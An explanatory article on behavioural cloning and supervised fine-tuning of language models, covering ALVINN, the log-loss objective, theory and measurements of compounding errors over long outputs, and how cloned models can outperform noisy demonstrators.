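# Behavioural cloning of language models and its sensitivity to demonstration data

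## What is behavioural cloning, and how are language models trained by it?

Behavioural cloning trains a model to imitate someone who can already do a task. The training data records each situation the person faced and the action they took, and the model learns to predict the action from the situation. It learns without trying actions to see what happens or having its attempts scored. Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning, the family of methods that learn from examples of behaviour, and the most common form when only recordings are available. It is used to train robots, self-driving cars and large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents. For language models, it is usually called supervised fine-tuning.

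### ALVINN

The standard early example of behavioural cloning is ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a small neural network that steered a van. It was built to take in a camera picture of the road and put out a steering direction. Dean Pomerleau, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, reported in *ALVINN* (1988) that this first version trained on 1,200 computer-drawn road scenes, each with its correct turn, and not yet on a driver's steering. It then drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus.

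Two years later, Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990) described training a network "on the fly" from a human driver. A person drove at about 4 miles per hour while the network trained with the live camera picture as input and the person's current steering direction as the desired output. The picture measured 30 by 32 pixels, and thirty output units represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. After about five minutes of training, the network could drive alone at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on parts of the road it had never seen.

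Before trying the method, Pomerleau warned in the 1988 paper that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, and that the network would also need examples of returning to the centre of the road after a mistake. A competent driver stays in the middle, so the recordings contain no pictures of the road from its edge and no steering corrections to go with them. Once the network is driving, it will eventually stray a little, and its camera will then produce a picture unlike anything in its training data. Researchers call this difference between the situations in the training data and those the model encounters in use "distribution shift".

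To fix this, software shifted and rotated each camera picture to make 14 more, as if the van stood up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointed up to six degrees off course. For each new picture, it computed the steering that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been aiming for. Pomerleau could generate these corrections, which no driver had made, because the camera's position relative to the ground was known exactly. Written text has no comparable geometry from which to compute corrections.

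### From steering to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each part of the driving problem has a counterpart in language modelling.

| General term | In ALVINN | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | The camera picture | The text so far |
| Action | A steering direction | The next token |
| Demonstrator | The driver | The writer, whether a person or another model |
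| Demonstration | A stretch of recorded driving | A prompt with a written answer, or an agent's full sequence of steps |
| Horizon (H) | The number of steering decisions in a drive | The number of tokens or steps in one attempt |

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is a policy because, given the text so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary (128,000 tokens in Meta's Llama 3) a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. A cloned model is one that learned its policy by behavioural cloning.

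Text is an easier setting than driving in one respect. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that a language model's environment is deterministic, because the next situation is the old text plus one more token. The van's next picture depends on the road as well as the steering. An agent that calls tools or reads web pages loses part of this advantage, because some of the text it must respond to comes from outside the model.

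Training needs a number that measures how badly the model's predictions fit the demonstrations. The most basic choice is to count mismatches between the predicted and the demonstrated action. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, begin with that version and then move to the one nearly everybody uses, the log loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the demonstrated action. For a prompt x and a demonstrated answer with tokens y₁, y₂, …, y_H, the loss is

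loss = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where π is the model's policy and the sum runs over all the tokens of the answer. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A demonstrated token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the loss; at probability one half it adds 0.69 nats, and at one in a hundred 4.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters, little by little, to bring down the total over all demonstrations.

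Foster and colleagues note that this same formula is the basis of autoregressive language modelling, in which a model predicts each token from the text before it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is therefore more than analogous to behavioural cloning. Zeng and colleagues write SFT out as a behavioural cloning procedure in three steps: receive the demonstrations and a class of policies, compute the loss, and output the parameters that minimise it. None of these steps involves judging whether an answer is good. Many papers call the demonstrator an "expert", but Foster and colleagues state that the expert's policy is arbitrary and need not be optimal.

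One can also treat the prompt as the situation and the whole answer as a single action, as Zeng and colleagues do in part of their work. The loss is the same, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The token-by-token view is more useful for studying what happens halfway through an answer.

The text that the model continues from differs between training and use. In the formula, the tokens to the right of the bar are the demonstrator's, so during training the model predicts token 50 from the demonstrator's first 49, even if it would have written something different at token 3. Engineers call this teacher forcing. In use, the model predicts token 50 from 49 tokens of its own. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, therefore classes SFT as off-policy learning, meaning that the training text came from somewhere other than the model being trained, whereas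 on-policy training uses the model's own outputs. For reasoning problems, the mismatch can arise without any error. *RASFT* (2026) observes that a written-out solution is only one of the possible paths, and that the model generates along paths of its own. The problem resembles ALVINN's at the edge of the road, though how far small departures grow over a long answer is disputed.

### Where cloning sits in the training of a language model

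Training usually begins with pretraining, in which a network with random initial parameters learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Zeng and colleagues put the figure for Llama 3 at more than 15 trillion tokens. The loss has the same form as above, so pretraining is formally cloning too, with everyone who wrote the text as a demonstrator. The model acquires most of its knowledge at this stage.

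Pretraining produces a base model, which is awkward to use. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the later stages of training, explains that a base model continues the user's text rather than answering it. On a web page, a question may be followed by an answer or by nine more questions, so the model may produce either. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fixes this by training the model further on demonstrations of the wanted behaviour, typically instructions paired with good responses. The model receives the prompt as context, but only the response tokens count towards the loss.

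Developers then train the model by reinforcement learning (RL) rather than imitation. The model tries actions, and training makes those that earn reward more likely. The reward may come from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer, or from a program that checks whether a sum is right or code passes its tests.

OpenAI's InstructGPT is the historical example of the whole sequence. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to write demonstrations, then fine-tuned GPT-3, its large base model at the time, on them. The SFT training set had 12,725 prompts, 11,295 from the contractors and 1,430 from customers. Fewer prompts than this were written separately, because a contractor would often write one instruction with several worked examples, and the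 team then built multiple training items from it by sampling different sets of those examples. The answers were short, with a median of 18 tokens for the contractors' prompts and 39 for the customers'.

The same team of contractors then ranked the models' outputs for some 33,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model on the rankings and used it for RL on another 31,000 prompts. In the contractors' comparisons, GPT-3 came last, GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt did better, the SFT model did better still, and the models further trained with RL did best. Cloning thus produced a good part of the improvement, and RL added to it. The researchers trained the SFT model for 16 passes over the data, although the log loss on held-out demonstrations had stopped improving after the first. The extra passes still raised both the reward model's scores and people's ratings, so a model can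 evidently learn to give answers people like better without getting better at predicting the demonstrator's exact tokens.

Paid writers now supply much less of the data. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open training recipe from Amazon, used 9,014,929 demonstrations from 17 public datasets and commissioned no new human writing. Several of those datasets consist wholly or partly of text generated by other models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which were themselves trained by cloning. The collection contained 44.5 billion tokens, of which 27.0 billion were in responses and counted towards the loss. Because the loss is a sum over tokens, long demonstrations contribute more to it than short ones. Mathematics and coding-agent examples made up 18.8% of the demonstrations but 49.1% of the tokens that counted.

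Seven stages of RL follow SFT in the Amazon recipe. Chang and colleagues nonetheless reject the view of SFT as a warm-up, and hold that it establishes broad abilities which RL then refines. (They are frank that some of their conclusions rest on training experience and not on controlled comparisons.)

There is no agreed size for an SFT dataset. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering more than ten million instruction–response pairs in Chinese and English down to fewer than 100,000. The training stages also vary. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model that learned from a larger one, Muse Spark, at nearly every step. In pretraining, it learned to match the larger model's token probabilities. Two phases of "mid-training" then added specialised material, and SFT used a mixture of human and synthetic demonstrations. Between SFT and RL, Meta added on-policy distillation,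 in which the model writes its own attempt and a teacher model scores each step. Meta says this was meant to address the shift between training text and the model's own output.

### Seven answers to three

A small example shows what the log loss rewards. Suppose ten demonstrations answer the same question, seven with A and three with B, and suppose each answer is a single token. Let p be the probability that the model gives to A, with the rest going to B. The average loss per demonstration is

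−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.7/p = 0.3/(1 − p), so p = 0.7. The loss is lowest there, at 0.61 nats, and rises on either side, to 0.69 at p = 0.5, 0.76 at p = 0.9 and 1.39 at p = 0.99. At p = 1 it is infinite, because the model assigns zero probability to what three of the ten demonstrators did.

This calculation doesn't depend on whether B is wrong. B could be a blunder, or A and B could be two equally good names for a cat, and the loss and the best-fitting model would be the same. That model answers B three times in ten when a program samples from its probabilities. A program that always takes the most probable token would get A every time, but the model's probabilities would be unchanged. The model copies the proportions in the data because it is trained on the log loss. If it were trained to minimise the expected share of mismatches, 0.7 − 0.4p, it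 would always answer A, because that share is lowest at p = 1.

Zeng and colleagues note that, in general, minimising the SFT loss minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model's answers from the demonstrators'. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero only when they are the same. In the example, the demonstrators' own variation accounts for 0.61 nats of the loss, and no model's loss can be lower. At p = 0.9, the loss is about 0.15 nats higher, and this excess is the KL divergence. Minimising the divergence in this direction leads to mode-covering behaviour, in which the model spreads its probability over everything the demonstrators did rather than settling on part of it.

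Sometimes the goal is to reproduce human mistakes. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026), a study of inventory control, simulates human managers, whose decisions are fallible in characteristic ways. The study fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on recorded human responses. It kept the full dataset, including imperfect decisions, to reproduce the distribution of the target population. This objective is right for a simulated manager, but for an assistant whose users want the correct answer, it is right only to the extent that the demonstrators were correct.

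The figure of 0.7 is an ideal that depends on the model being able to represent the demonstrators' policy, an assumption Foster and colleagues call realizability, and on training finding the minimum of the loss. Zeng and colleagues caution that exact minimisation is not achievable for neural networks, and say they know of no study of how the remaining error affects performance. Real datasets also seldom contain the same question ten times, so a model has to pool what it learns across similar prompts. The loss does not determine which prompts the model treats as similar.

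### What the method requires of its data

The demonstrated actions have to be mostly right. ALVINN's drivers occasionally steered wrongly for a moment. The network kept a working set of 200 pictures, and new pictures constantly replaced old ones. Two thirds of the replacements removed the pictures whose steering it already predicted best. Used alone, this rule would have let the driver's errors accumulate, because the network could never learn to predict them. The other third of the replacements were therefore random, as Pomerleau explained in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991). Makers of language models also filter their demonstrations. Of the trajectories it collected from Muse Spark, Meta kept only those with a reward above a threshold.

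The demonstrations also need coverage, meaning that they include the situations and actions that matter in use. One gap was recovery from the edge of the road. Another arose whenever the driver took a long straight stretch late in training, because the network would "forget" curves and learn to steer straight ahead. On a dirt road with a ditch along its right side, the network drove well in one direction but swerved from side to side in the other. Pomerleau found that it had only weak detectors for the road itself and had relied on the ditch, which was now on the left. The training pictures and steering directions had all been accurate, but no picture distinguished following the road from following the ditch.

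Lastly, the record has to show the model what the demonstrator saw. ALVINN's 960 pixels captured only a small part of a driver's view, which was enough for following a road but not for handling a fork. Pomerleau reported in 1988 that at a fork the network might output two widely different directions, one for each branch, and that the steering would often swing between them. A person chooses a branch by destination, which a picture of the road doesn't contain. Anything the demonstrator knew or saw that is missing from the record is hidden information. The opposite mismatch occurs when the record contains things the demonstrator never saw. When preparing Muse Spark's trajectories, Meta removed operational metadata that had not been visible to the model, along with rewards and graders' outputs.

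Text can leave out much more than a destination. A written answer does not record whether its author looked the fact up, remembered it or guessed. A transcript of people working together contains their words but not the grounding of those words, which is their connection to the things, states and actions they describe. It may also contain private information, which one party holds and others are not meant to learn, without showing who was allowed to know it.

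## Do small errors grow as a cloned model continues from its own output?

A cloned model's mistakes become part of the text it continues from and may lead to further mistakes. The more they cause, the shorter the tasks the model can handle. Theorists have shown that the loss in performance can grow with the square of the task's length under some assumptions, but does not depend on length under others. The answer for language models therefore depends largely on which assumptions hold for them.

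### One slip in a hundred steps

The pessimistic answer, which comes from robotics, is that small errors can compound. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, considered a model that picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations its demonstrator meets. If each step of the task costs between 0 and 1, the model's total cost over H steps can exceed the demonstrator's by as much as εH². The excess can grow with the square of H because the model can make a mistake at any step, and a single mistake can raise the cost of all the steps that follow.

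Take ε = 0.01 and H = 100. If every error is isolated, the model loses one step in 100 on average. Now suppose instead that the first error leads to situations absent from the data, and that the model never gets back. Step t then survives only if all of the first t choices were right, which has probability 0.99ᵗ. The expected number of lost steps is

100 − (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 37

The bound itself gives εH² = 100, which is uninformative because only 100 steps can be lost. The quadratic growth is easier to see when errors are rarer. At ε = 0.001, the same calculation gives 4.9 lost steps out of 100 and 18.8 out of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of lost steps.

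Small errors can grow even when their effects are not permanent. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the model predicts each output from the previous one. Their formula for the expected number of mistakes matches a string of bits in which an error flips every later bit until a second error flips them back. With an error rate of ε = 0.01 and 100 steps, the formula gives about 29 mistakes.

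How much small errors grow depends on how much performance one wrong action loses if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. Ross and colleagues call the largest such loss u, and later papers call the property recoverability. If the demonstrator would recover within a few steps, as a driver can from the edge of the road, u is a small constant and the total extra loss is at most uεH. With u = 3, the example loses three steps. u can be much larger when the demonstrator could not recover, as when a car has fallen into a ravine.

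In this better bound, however, ε is the error rate in situations the model reaches, whereas recorded demonstrations can only be used to measure the error rate in situations the demonstrator reaches. ALVINN's drivers could also steer back, but ordinary recordings of their driving did not show them doing so. Ross and colleagues therefore had the demonstrator label situations the model had reached, a method called DAgger.

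### Exposure bias in early language models

Researchers in text generation call the same problem exposure bias, because training exposes the model only to the demonstrator's text. For several years they disagreed about whether it mattered.

In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) doubted that small errors grow as a model continues from its own output. They trained a 16-layer model on Wikipedia articles, gave it either a real opening or one it had written itself, and compared the quality of what it wrote next. If errors grew, real openings should have helped, and longer ones should have helped more. For openings of 20 to 60 words, the two kinds scored within 0.3% of each other on BLEU, a measure of overlap with real text. Intact real openings scored only 6–10% better than real openings with their words shuffled. They called this ability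 to continue sensibly from damaged text "self-recovery".

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. Because teacher forcing is a form of behavioural cloning, they applied its error bounds, which put a language model's accumulated error between εH and εH². They then measured this error for the 117-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) on continuations of Wikipedia text up to 512 tokens long. Another copy of GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia, served as the demonstrator. The accumulated error grew almost quadratically. It was 61% above the lower bound of εH when the model always took the most probable token, and 39% above it with ordinary sampling.

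These results are closer than they look. At 512 tokens the ceiling is 512 times the floor, while a 61% excess puts the error at only 1.6 times the floor. The measures also differ: He et al. looked at the quality of a short stretch of text, whereas Arora et al. added up every departure from the demonstrator's probabilities. Small models of that period did drift, but far more slowly than in the worst case.

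### How length can drop out

The optimistic answer starts from the log loss. Foster and colleagues proved that a cloned model's expected shortfall in reward, compared with its demonstrator, is of order

R log|Π| / n

Here n is the number of demonstrations, R is the largest total reward that one attempt can earn, and |Π| is the number of policies that training could choose among. H does not appear in the formula. The result requires that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation (that it is deterministic) and that one of the available policies matches it exactly. The model must also use the same parameters at every step. Otherwise each step adds its own set of choices, so log|Π| grows in proportion to H and the result depends on length again.

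The proof works with whole trajectories, meaning complete sequences of situations and actions. Since the log loss comes out the same for the whole answer as for its tokens one by one, minimising it amounts to fitting a distribution over complete trajectories, with each demonstration counting as one observation, however long it is. Foster and colleagues measure the quality of the fit by squared Hellinger distance. For two distributions P and Q over trajectories o, this is

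D²(P, Q) = Σₒ (√P(o) − √Q(o))²

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when they have no trajectory in common. Standard statistical theory bounds it by a term of order log|Π|/n, and H again does not appear in the bound.

The remaining step is to relate distance to reward, using the probability that the model departs from the demonstrator anywhere in an attempt. Until the first departure, the two are in exactly the same situations, so this probability is the same whether it is measured on the demonstrator's runs, as in training, or on the model's own, as in use. For a deterministic demonstrator, this probability is at most four times the squared Hellinger distance, and a departure can lower the reward by at most R.

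With the constants included, the shortfall is at most 8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million candidate policies (|Π|), 10,000 demonstrations (n), R = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.014, whether answers are ten tokens long or ten thousand. A neural network has far more than a million possible parameter settings, so some measure of its complexity has to replace ln|Π|. Foster and colleagues leave open which measure is right in general.

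None of this contradicts the εH² bound. The classical argument treats ε, the error rate per step, as given, but ε can shrink as the task gets longer. Suppose a model has a one in 100 chance of departing from the demonstrator in a 100-step attempt, and its departures are single errors scattered over the steps. Its error rate per step is then about one in 10,000, and εH² is about one step, instead of the 100 steps that an error rate of one in 100 per step would give. The rate can shrink because longer demonstrations contain more decisions to learn from, and a model that shares parameters across steps can use all of them.

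Real training also stops short of the minimum loss. According to Foster and colleagues, the shortfall then rises by about R times the leftover loss, summed over a whole demonstration. An excess of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 0.1 nats over 100 tokens and 1 nat over 1,000. If training leaves a roughly fixed excess on each token, the bound therefore grows in proportion to the length H, not its square.

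### Robots, games and brackets

Foster and colleagues tested the theory in settings where they could vary the horizon. In each, one neural network served as the demonstrator and another of the same design, starting from random parameters, learned to copy it. The second network was therefore capable of representing the demonstrator's behaviour. Foster and colleagues scaled the rewards so that a longer attempt did not bring a higher total reward.

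In Walker2d, where a simulated figure learns to walk, the shortfall stayed about the same as the horizon rose from 50 to 500 steps. In the Atari game BeamRider, it fell slightly, perhaps because longer recordings contain more examples. These results fit the theorem, but they don't show that the log loss was responsible, because training on squared error worked about as well in Walker2d.

The text experiment had a different result. A small transformer learned to complete strings of three kinds of brackets, closing each in the right order, and earned a reward of 1 if the result was valid. With the number of demonstrations fixed, its shortfall grew with the length of the completion. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task getting harder, because a longer string needs a more complex policy and so a larger log|Π|. As evidence, they point out that the size of the demonstrator's weights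 also grew with length, though weight size is only a rough proxy for complexity. Even if they are right, a model trained to write longer texts would still get worse unless it had more demonstrations.

Most demonstrators are not deterministic. Two people will word the answer to the same question differently, and so will one model sampled twice. Foster and colleagues show that the main term in the shortfall is then of order √(σ² log|Π|/n), where σ² measures how much the demonstrator's own random choices affect its reward. Halving this term takes four times as many demonstrations, compared with twice as many for a deterministic demonstrator. A single departure from a deterministic demonstrator is enough to show an error, but it takes many samples to recognise that a model says A 60% of the time when it should say it 70% of the time.

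If an attempt receives only a single final grade, σ² is at most R², and the number of demonstrations needed still doesn't depend on the attempt's length, H. But if every step can earn a reward, that number can grow with H². In the worst case, no method can avoid this, even one that questions the demonstrator during training. Foster and colleagues show that the growth is linear in H if no single action, good or bad, changes the expected total reward by more than a constant.

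### A demonstrator the model cannot represent

The assumption most likely to fail is that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the demonstrator. A small model may lack the capacity to match a large one, and a model that lacks information the demonstrator had may be unable to match it at any size. Statisticians call this misspecification. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied how close a training method then gets to the best policy the model can represent. If that policy is at squared Hellinger distance D* from the demonstrator, a method with approximation factor C learns a policy within C × D* of the demonstrator, given enough data.

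In principle, C can be a constant independent of length. The method that achieves this compares candidate policies in pairs, using the probabilities they give to whole demonstrations, and picks the policy whose strongest rival beats it by the smallest margin. The comparison score is bounded, so no single demonstration can dominate the result. The search over pairs makes the method impractical for language models.

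For the log loss, C can grow in proportion to H. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a broader result, which they call the next-token prediction barrier. Any method that fits the policy one position at a time incurs a factor of order H in some cases, even with unlimited data and full knowledge of the demonstrator's probabilities. The theorem gives little reason for concern, though, because its proof uses policies that share no parameters between positions, unlike a transformer, and an example in which D* is only 2⁻ᴴ, which is still tiny when multiplied by H. Rohatgi and colleagues say that finding a stronger example is an open problem.

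*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example of the log loss failing when prompts share a parameter. A model with a single parameter θ between 0 and 1 writes strings of zeros and ones. For most prompts, the demonstrator tosses a fair coin for each token, which θ = 0 reproduces exactly. For one prompt in H, the demonstrator writes only ones. Raising θ makes ones much more likely on the rare prompt, but also slightly more likely on all the others.

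The Hellinger distance is smallest near θ = 0, where the model gets the common prompts right and the rare one wrong. Minimizing the log loss instead gives θ = 1. With H = 100, the rare prompt adds 69 nats to the θ = 0 model's loss each time it appears, because the loss adds up over 100 badly predicted tokens. This outweighs slightly worse predictions on every other prompt. The squared Hellinger distance is then about 0.08 at θ = 1, against 0.02 at θ = 0. With H = 10,000, it is about 300 times larger at θ = 1 than at θ = 0. More data would not help, because θ = 1 minimizes the log loss even with infinite data.

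This example has no exposure bias because each token, given the prompt, is independent of the ones before it, so an early error can't affect later tokens. The model does badly on long outputs because training resulted in a poor compromise. A fall in quality with length is therefore not enough to show that errors are compounding.

Jiang and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm for a simple family of models with two possible tokens and fixed features. Its factor grows with √H rather than H, so for a 10,000-token output it is 100 rather than 10,000. They prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method that returns a model from the same family can do better for all problem sizes. Nobody has shown that the algorithm carries over to neural networks.

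Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026) object in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* that the problem comes from how distance is measured. If one uses the KL divergence between whole sequences, log-loss training gets within a constant factor of the best available policy at any length. H then appears in the error from having limited data, which more demonstrations can reduce. The mathematical point is fair, but log loss minimises KL divergence, so it is unsurprising that it does well by that measure. In the coin-tossing example, every value of θ has a KL divergence of at least 0.31 nats, and staying within a constant factor of that is weak evidence that typical outputs are good. For a task graded between 0 and 1, the largest possible shortfall in score depends on a bounded distance closely related to Hellinger distance, so Hellinger distance is the better guide to what a user would notice.

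### Chat answers, long reasoning and agents

Transformers share their parameters across positions, so that assumption holds for all three uses. The others hold unevenly.

A chat answer usually gets one rating and a mathematics problem one mark, which keeps R at 1. *Projected Distillation* (2026) points out that when only the final answer counts, the loss can never exceed 1, even if a bound in H or H² is larger. An agent that works through a queue of customer requests can earn or lose reward on each one, so its R grows with the length of the job.

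The assumption that the demonstrator is deterministic fails for nearly all text, because people and models that sample their answers can both respond differently to the same prompt. The assumption that the cloned model can represent the demonstrator's behaviour is doubtful whenever a small model copies a large one, as Muse Glimmer did with Muse Spark, or a model copies people who knew more than they wrote down.

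The three differ most in how easily the model can recover from an error. In a chat answer, a good sentence can still follow a clumsy one. In a long calculation, a wrong intermediate value makes the result wrong unless the model corrects it, which it can only have learned to do from demonstrations that contain corrections or from some other kind of training. An agent with tools can delete a file or send an email, which later steps may be unable to undo.

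### Accuracy against length

Recent measurements on finished models show how errors build up in practice. They cannot isolate the effect of cloning, because most of these models were trained with reinforcement learning as well as supervised fine-tuning.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) used a task with nothing to plan or remember. The prompt contained a dictionary that gave each word a number, and on each turn the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Even so, when the best model, Qwen3-32B, answered without reasoning first, it made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

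If each step succeeded independently with probability p, a model would complete t steps with probability pᵗ. It would then have an even chance of completing 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, or 693 steps at 99.9%. The models did worse than this because their accuracy on each turn fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a record of mistakes with more mistakes.

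This is the clearest evidence that the classical mechanism operates in modern language models, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected by errors in the history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation, or they may have been unaffected because they worked out each turn afresh, without seeing their earlier reasoning. Removing the earlier turns also helped models that did not reason, so at least part of the benefit needs no new training.

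Reasoning also let models complete much longer tasks. Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's figure would mean about one error in 10,000 additions. These were the leading models of 2025, and later ones have taken on far longer tasks.

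However, independence is a poor assumption in some tasks. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the full strategy for Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of n pieces swap places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. They asked for each move in a separate call that contained only the current position, so earlier mistakes and reasoning could not influence the model. They also took repeated votes on each move. GPT-5.2 solved all of the 224-move puzzles, none of the 255-move puzzles and 96% of the 288-move puzzles.

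A steady error rate per step cannot produce that pattern. Pushkin and Abbé found that most moves had almost no errors, while on a few the model was wrong more than half the time. Voting did not help on those moves because the model kept making the same mistake. Different models failed in largely different positions, so the puzzle alone did not explain the errors. Having the model write out the next eight moves did help, because it gave the model a chance to detect that a bad move led to no progress. For OpenAI's smaller o4-mini, this raised the success rate on the 195-move puzzle from zero to 76%. The number of steps mattered less on this puzzle than whether the route passed through one of the few positions that the model reliably got wrong.

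## What does a cloned model learn from demonstrations that contain mistakes?

A cloned model can do better than its demonstrators if they make different mistakes, because the right answer is often still the most common one. If they all make the same mistake, the model copies it. In a long demonstration, a mistake near the start changes every situation that follows, so the model may learn little from the rest of the recording.

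### The most common answer

In the earlier example of ten demonstrations, seven with A and three with B, the best-fitting model gave A a probability of 0.7. If A is right, always choosing the more likely answer is more accurate than the demonstrators, who were right 70% of the time. But if B is right and seven of the ten people share a misconception, sampling from the model gives the right answer 30% of the time, and always choosing the more likely answer never does.

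Most programs work somewhere between these two settings. A number called the temperature, τ, controls how strongly they favour likely tokens. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. At τ = 1, A's probability stays at 0.7. At τ = 0.5 it rises to 0.84, at τ = 0.25 to 0.97, and near zero the program almost always picks A.

The right answer has to appear more often in the demonstrations than any single wrong answer, but it doesn't need a majority. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, simulated three annotators, one who gave the right label 90% of the time and two who did so 10% of the time. Each labelled a separate part of the training questions, so with equal parts about 37% of the labels were right. Ghiasvand and colleagues then fine-tuned Flan-T5 Large, a model with 780 million parameters, on five multiple-choice tests.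 The middle column below follows from the annotators' error rates, and the last two give the model's accuracy.

| Test (number of options) | Share of labels on each wrong option | After training on correct labels | After training on the noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (2) | 63% | 78% | 26% |
| PubMedQA (3) | 32% | 71% | 44% |
| ARC (4) | 21% | 65% | 54% |
| OpenBookQA (4) | 21% | 72% | 61% |
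| RiddleSense (5) | 16% | 68% | 50% |

With four options, the wrong labels were split among three answers, and the correct answer remained the most common. With two options, all the wrong labels fell on a single answer, so the model learned to prefer it and scored far below the 50% it would have got by guessing.

### Chess players rated below 1,000

A cloned model can outperform the people it copies. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean that a cloned model earns a higher average reward than its best demonstrator. They prove that in their setting this never happens at a temperature of 1. If every demonstrator is equally likely to have answered any given question, the best-fitting model is the average of their policies, so its expected reward is the average of theirs and cannot exceed the best. At a low enough temperature, transcendence can occur even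 with one demonstrator, if that demonstrator knows the right answer but makes random mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They used ten months of games published by Lichess, a free chess site, about a billion in total. They trained three 50-million-parameter transformers on games by players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500 respectively. The models received each game as a string of characters, without a board, the rules or the players' ratings, and learned to predict the next character. Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a chess engine.

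At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of around 1,500. They surpassed their data only at low temperatures, as the theory predicted. Most of the gain came from a few positions. A weak player can play sensibly for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder, and different players blunder in different places. Lowering the temperature of the 1,000 model raised its estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points in an average position, but by more than five in some. It also raised how often the model's move matched Stockfish's first choice, from 23% to 30%.

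The third model did not surpass the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 plays like a 1,500 player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of a 1,500 player compared with a 2,000 player. The stronger players' moves were less varied in the positions common enough to measure, mostly openings and endgames. The explanation is plausible, but nobody varied the diversity of the chess data while holding the players' strength fixed.

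The model could rarely take a literal vote among moves played in the same position, because almost every chess position after about move 15 is new. It must have pooled moves from positions that it represented as similar. Zhang and colleagues say plainly that they have shown only the removal of errors, not a new kind of reasoning.

### Who writes about what

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested what a model needs to outperform its demonstrators. The researchers replaced the names in a real database of facts with fictional ones, so that no model could have known the facts beforehand, and had simulated demonstrators write short paragraphs about the entries. In one experiment, each demonstrator knew a random 20% of the facts and held a randomly chosen false belief about each of the others. After fine-tuning on 100 such demonstrators, GPT-2 completed more than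 80% of the facts correctly at temperature 0 and close to 20% at temperature 1. For a typical fact, the correct name was the most common answer, because about 20 demonstrators gave it while the other 80 were spread over many wrong names.

Real people who don't know a subject often make the same mistake about it, and then voting fails. A model can still beat every one of its demonstrators if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's, so that on an even mix of questions each scores 60%. If the specialist wrote 80% of the recorded answers in each field, a model that copies the proportions is right

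0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%

of the time, even at temperature 1. If both had written equally often about everything, it would score 60%, as the proof by Zhang and colleagues requires. For two demonstrators a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that the model can beat both only if

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

where r is a demonstrator's expected reward on a question, g is the share of the recorded answers to it that the demonstrator wrote, and E is the average over test questions. In words, whoever knows more about a question must tend to write more of its answers. In their experiments this worked even with demonstrators who each knew only 1% of the facts. With enough of them, all keeping closely to their own subjects, the model's accuracy came close to 100%.

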